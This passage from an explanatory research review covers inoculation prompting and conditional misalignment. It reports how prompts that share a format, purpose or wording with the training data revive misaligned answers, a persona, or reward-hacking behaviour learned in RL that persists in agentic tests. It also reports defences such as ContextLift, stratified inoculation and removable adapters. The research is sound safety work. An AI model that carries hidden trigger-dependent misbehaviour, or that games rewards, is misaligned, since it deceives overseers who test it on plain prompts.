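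Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which look nothing like it. The reminder here was a system prompt that asked for answers formatted like Python code. The table includes two further experiments. In one, the helpful conversations came after the insecure code, and in the other, users had requested the code for teaching.

| Model and training | Misaligned, plain questions | Misaligned, with a reminder |
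|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | About 0.1% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code for teaching | Near zero | 0.3% |

Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate with the reminder only from 22.3% to 25.0%. Without the reminder, the rate stayed under 0.4% at both shares. Adding more helpful conversations therefore did little to reduce the behaviour when the reminder was present, at least in this range. It helped more for GPT-4.1, whose rate was 31.2% with 20% insecure code and 43.3% with 90%.

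Helpful conversations worked much better when they came afterwards. The remaining 0.41% came mainly from two of the eight questions, and most of the triggered behaviour had gone. Dubiński and colleagues recount a more realistic and less reassuring case, in which Monte MacDiarmid's team at Anthropic gave chat-based safety training to models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

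### An innocent purpose can become a cue

Models trained on insecure code requested for a security class had seemed free of broad misalignment, perhaps because the request gave an innocent explanation for the code. Dubiński and colleagues tested such models with questions from a user preparing material for a class, and GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. In a repeat of the experiment, the average rate was 8.0%, but the rate on a question about gender roles was 30.4%.

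The reminder also included a statement that the answer would contain no deliberate errors, so the model was responding to the classroom setting, not to a request for something bad. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same reminder. GPT-4o hardly reacted to it, so a teaching purpose may be a much better safeguard in some models than in others.

### Similar and opposite instructions

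Inoculation prompting also leaves cues that can bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction from the previous section. The models gave misaligned answers even when the system prompt only told them to be honest or truthful. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

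A second experiment mixed 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, into 3,000 ordinary training examples. The 90 answers shared an unusual format. When a later question used that format, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding an instruction to the training data to adopt an unexpected character during role-play reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. When the test prompt included the same instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%, far above the rate in models trained without it.

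An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also revived the persona at substantial rates. A request to be funny while role-playing had no effect on some models and brought out the persona 90% of the time in others, although the models differed only in the randomness of training. When the researchers inoculated models with a differently worded instruction, only close paraphrases of it revived the persona. A developer can't count in advance on the persona staying confined to close paraphrases or on it returning under other prompts.

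These results are a particular problem for written warnings. A sentence and its negation share a subject and most of their words, so a model that associates a behaviour with those words may produce it in response to either.

### Examples the model already expected

According to the explanation of inoculation in the previous section, a model learns less from an example to which it already assigns a high probability. If a model writes the bad examples itself, under the same instruction used with them in training, it should therefore learn little association between the bad behaviour and that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with wrong answers to trivia questions and with insecure code for teaching. The table shows misaligned answers when the training instruction or, in the last row, a classroom reminder was present.

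| Model and examples | Written by another model | Written by the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

Without the teaching purpose, the same kind of self-written code made GPT-4.1 misaligned on 28.7% of plain questions, compared with 57.7% for code from another model. The 0% therefore does not simply mean that self-written code has no effect on the model.

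Qwen's result may not be a real exception, because the researchers had filtered the answers by arbitrary rules, such as rejecting any with a word beginning with "s", so that training would have some effect. The answers that passed may have been unusual even for the model that wrote them. When the researchers instead ranked answers from five models by how likely Qwen was to produce them, misalignment rose from 2.7% with the most likely answers to 15.8% with the fourth most likely. DeepSeek's rate rose from 0.2% to 8.7%. Misalignment therefore seems to depend more on how unlikely the examples are for the model being trained than on which model wrote them.

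Cues were also weaker when the training examples included reasoning. DeepSeek's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the wrong answers came with the reasoning behind them, which typically noted that the user wanted a wrong answer. But these answers came from a different dataset than the one behind the 18.4%, and training on them without the reasoning gave a rate of 6.3%. Only the drop from 6.3% to 3.1% is clearly due to the reasoning.

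### Predicting which prompts revive the behaviour

If opposite instructions can act as triggers, comparing the wording of prompts is a poor way to find them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* compares the model's internal states instead. The researchers inoculated two Qwen2.5 models (7 and 14 billion weights) against five kinds of bad advice. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of a prompt, just before it answered, and measured how closely these matched its average activations on the training prompts.

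Prompts that put the model in a similar state tended to revive the behaviour. The rank correlation between similarity of state and the behaviour's return was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Similarity of meaning, measured with a separate text-comparison model, correlated less strongly, at 0.67 and 0.51.

The gap was wider for a harmless habit, writing in capitals. The correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for internal similarity and −0.24 and −0.19 for text similarity, so prompts closer in meaning to the training instruction were slightly less likely to bring back the capitals. This is probably because the test included instructions not to use capitals, which resemble the text of the original instruction, and requests for announcements, which don't.

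These are correlations, and the researchers did not alter the internal states to see whether that changed the behaviour. A developer could still use the measure to rank suspicious prompts, but someone has to think of the prompts first.

### Showing good behaviour in the same setting

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) traces conditional misalignment to a false association. In a training set of bad medical advice mixed with general safe conversations, medical situations appear only with bad answers. The model can therefore predict a bad answer from the medical situation, whatever the user asks. Adding safe conversations doesn't help if none of them mentions a medical situation.

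Their repair copies sentences from the training data in which users describe their situation, and adds them to safe examples on other subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal and medical advice, adding safe examples equal to 20% of the data. With ordinary safe examples, a one-sentence reminder of the subject produced misaligned answers 18.9% (security), 41.9% (legal) and 58.2% (medical) of the time. Adding a copied sentence to half of the safe examples cut these rates to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%, with no extra training.

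Sentences from everyday conversations produced about three quarters of this improvement, so much of the benefit came from seeing any personal situation followed by a good answer. The repair stopped the misbehaviour from spreading, but the models still gave bad advice at least 93% of the time when asked directly for advice in the training subject.

### Labelling only the mixed examples

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to inoculation prompting in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They consider data in which most examples combine something useful with something unwanted, such as reckless financial advice that uses correct terminology. Ordinary inoculation adds a request for bad behaviour to every example, so the model never sees good behaviour without that request.

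Their method, stratified inoculation, needs a small set of examples known to be clean, here 5% of the data. The mixed examples keep the request. The clean ones each appear about five times, under varied prompts that include neutral instructions, unrelated facts and direct rejections of the request. The table shows the average strength of the unwanted trait, from 0 to 100, under prompts that did not ask for it.

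| Unwanted trait | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Training on clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering agreement | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Stratified inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment for all three kinds of harmful advice, for example from 29.3% to 10.6% with medical advice. It preserved more of the useful trait too, except with financial advice, where the use of technical terms fell by 7.8 points.

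The method depends on the clean examples being clean, because mixed examples among them strengthen the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts. It also leaves the original trigger in place. The model trained to avoid capitals scored 90.6 for capitals when the prompt included the training instruction again.

The last column assumes a developer has a full set of clean data, which is often unrealistic. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tried deleting the mixed examples and repeating the 5% of clean ones for the same number of training steps. On a scale where 1 is the level after ordinary training on mixed data, the unwanted trait averaged 0.05 with deletion and 0.12 with stratified inoculation. But with deletion the models retained less of the useful trait, and those trained on financial advice produced many garbled answers. Deletion is still a serious alternative when the clean examples are varied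 enough to train on alone.

### Removing the trigger with the module

*Inoculation Adapters* replaces the instruction with a small trained module. The researchers first train the module on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They freeze this module, attach it to the model and train a second module on the mixed data. Because the first module already supplies the bad behaviour, training pushes the second less strongly to learn it. After training, they remove the first module and keep the second.

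A prompt cannot restore the discarded module, so there is good reason to expect fewer hidden triggers. Three experiments tested prompts that negated the inoculation instruction, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Ordinary inoculation left models vulnerable to such prompts, while the basic module created no new triggers. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none that worked better on models trained with the basic module than on the original models.

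The basic module also suppressed more of the useful trait than an instruction did. Two variants learned when to weaken the module during training and kept more of the useful trait. However, one left some weak triggers, and the other left clear triggers in two of the three experiments. The uncertainty across nine experiments was wide, so the size of any overall advantage is unclear. The method also needs a separate set of bad examples, although these can come from an unrelated subject.

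### What carries over to pretraining

These are fine-tuning results, mostly from a few thousand examples. Dubiński and colleagues expect them to matter for pretraining too, since a pretraining corpus also mixes a little bad text with much harmless text. The mechanism should carry over because the training objective is the same, and a prompt's subject, format and wording can stand in for a missing tag. Experiments closer to pretraining are consistent with this. Hostile prompts drew toxic text from models trained with control tokens from the start, and ordinary words related to O'Brien and colleagues' quarantine token brought back bad advice after midtraining.

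Like the children who had watched the attacker being scolded, a model may have learned more than it shows when tested on plain prompts.

The returning behaviour is much less certain to be as broad. In the fine-tuning data, an assistant gives every bad answer, so the model can learn something about the assistant's character. Many different people wrote the insults and bad advice on the web, and the model is not yet an assistant during pretraining. Tagged abuse might therefore return only as abuse. Stories about misbehaving AI are more likely to have broad effects, because they describe how an AI behaves.

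A subject alone should also be a weaker cue in pretraining, because the web has plenty of safe fish recipes and the fish experiment had none. The danger is greater in a narrow field where a classifier tags most of the available text. Developers could reduce it by including untagged harmless text on the same subjects and in the same formats. This would be the pretraining equivalent of Mai and Kaczér's repair, but it needs testing at pretraining scale.

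Two other differences between pretraining and fine-tuning have opposite effects. People wrote most pretraining text, so pretraining largely lacks the advantage of examples that a model wrote itself. But a pretrained model then goes through a great deal of harmless training, and such training greatly weakened the coding cue in GPT-4o. Fine-tuning experiments can't show which effect is stronger after trillions of tokens.

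Roland and colleagues built a closer counterpart to the removable module in pretraining. They trained separate weights on hazardous subjects and could switch those weights off. Their results concern knowledge, so someone would still have to test whether the same design prevents unwanted behaviour from returning.

A direct test would pretrain three models on the same corpus, with the harmful text tagged in one, deleted from another and left unmarked in the third. After identical post-training, researchers would try prompts that share a subject, a format or some wording with the harmful passages but never include the tag. If the tagged model behaved as well as the filtered model on plain prompts but worse on these related ones, tagging would have hidden the behaviour without removing it.
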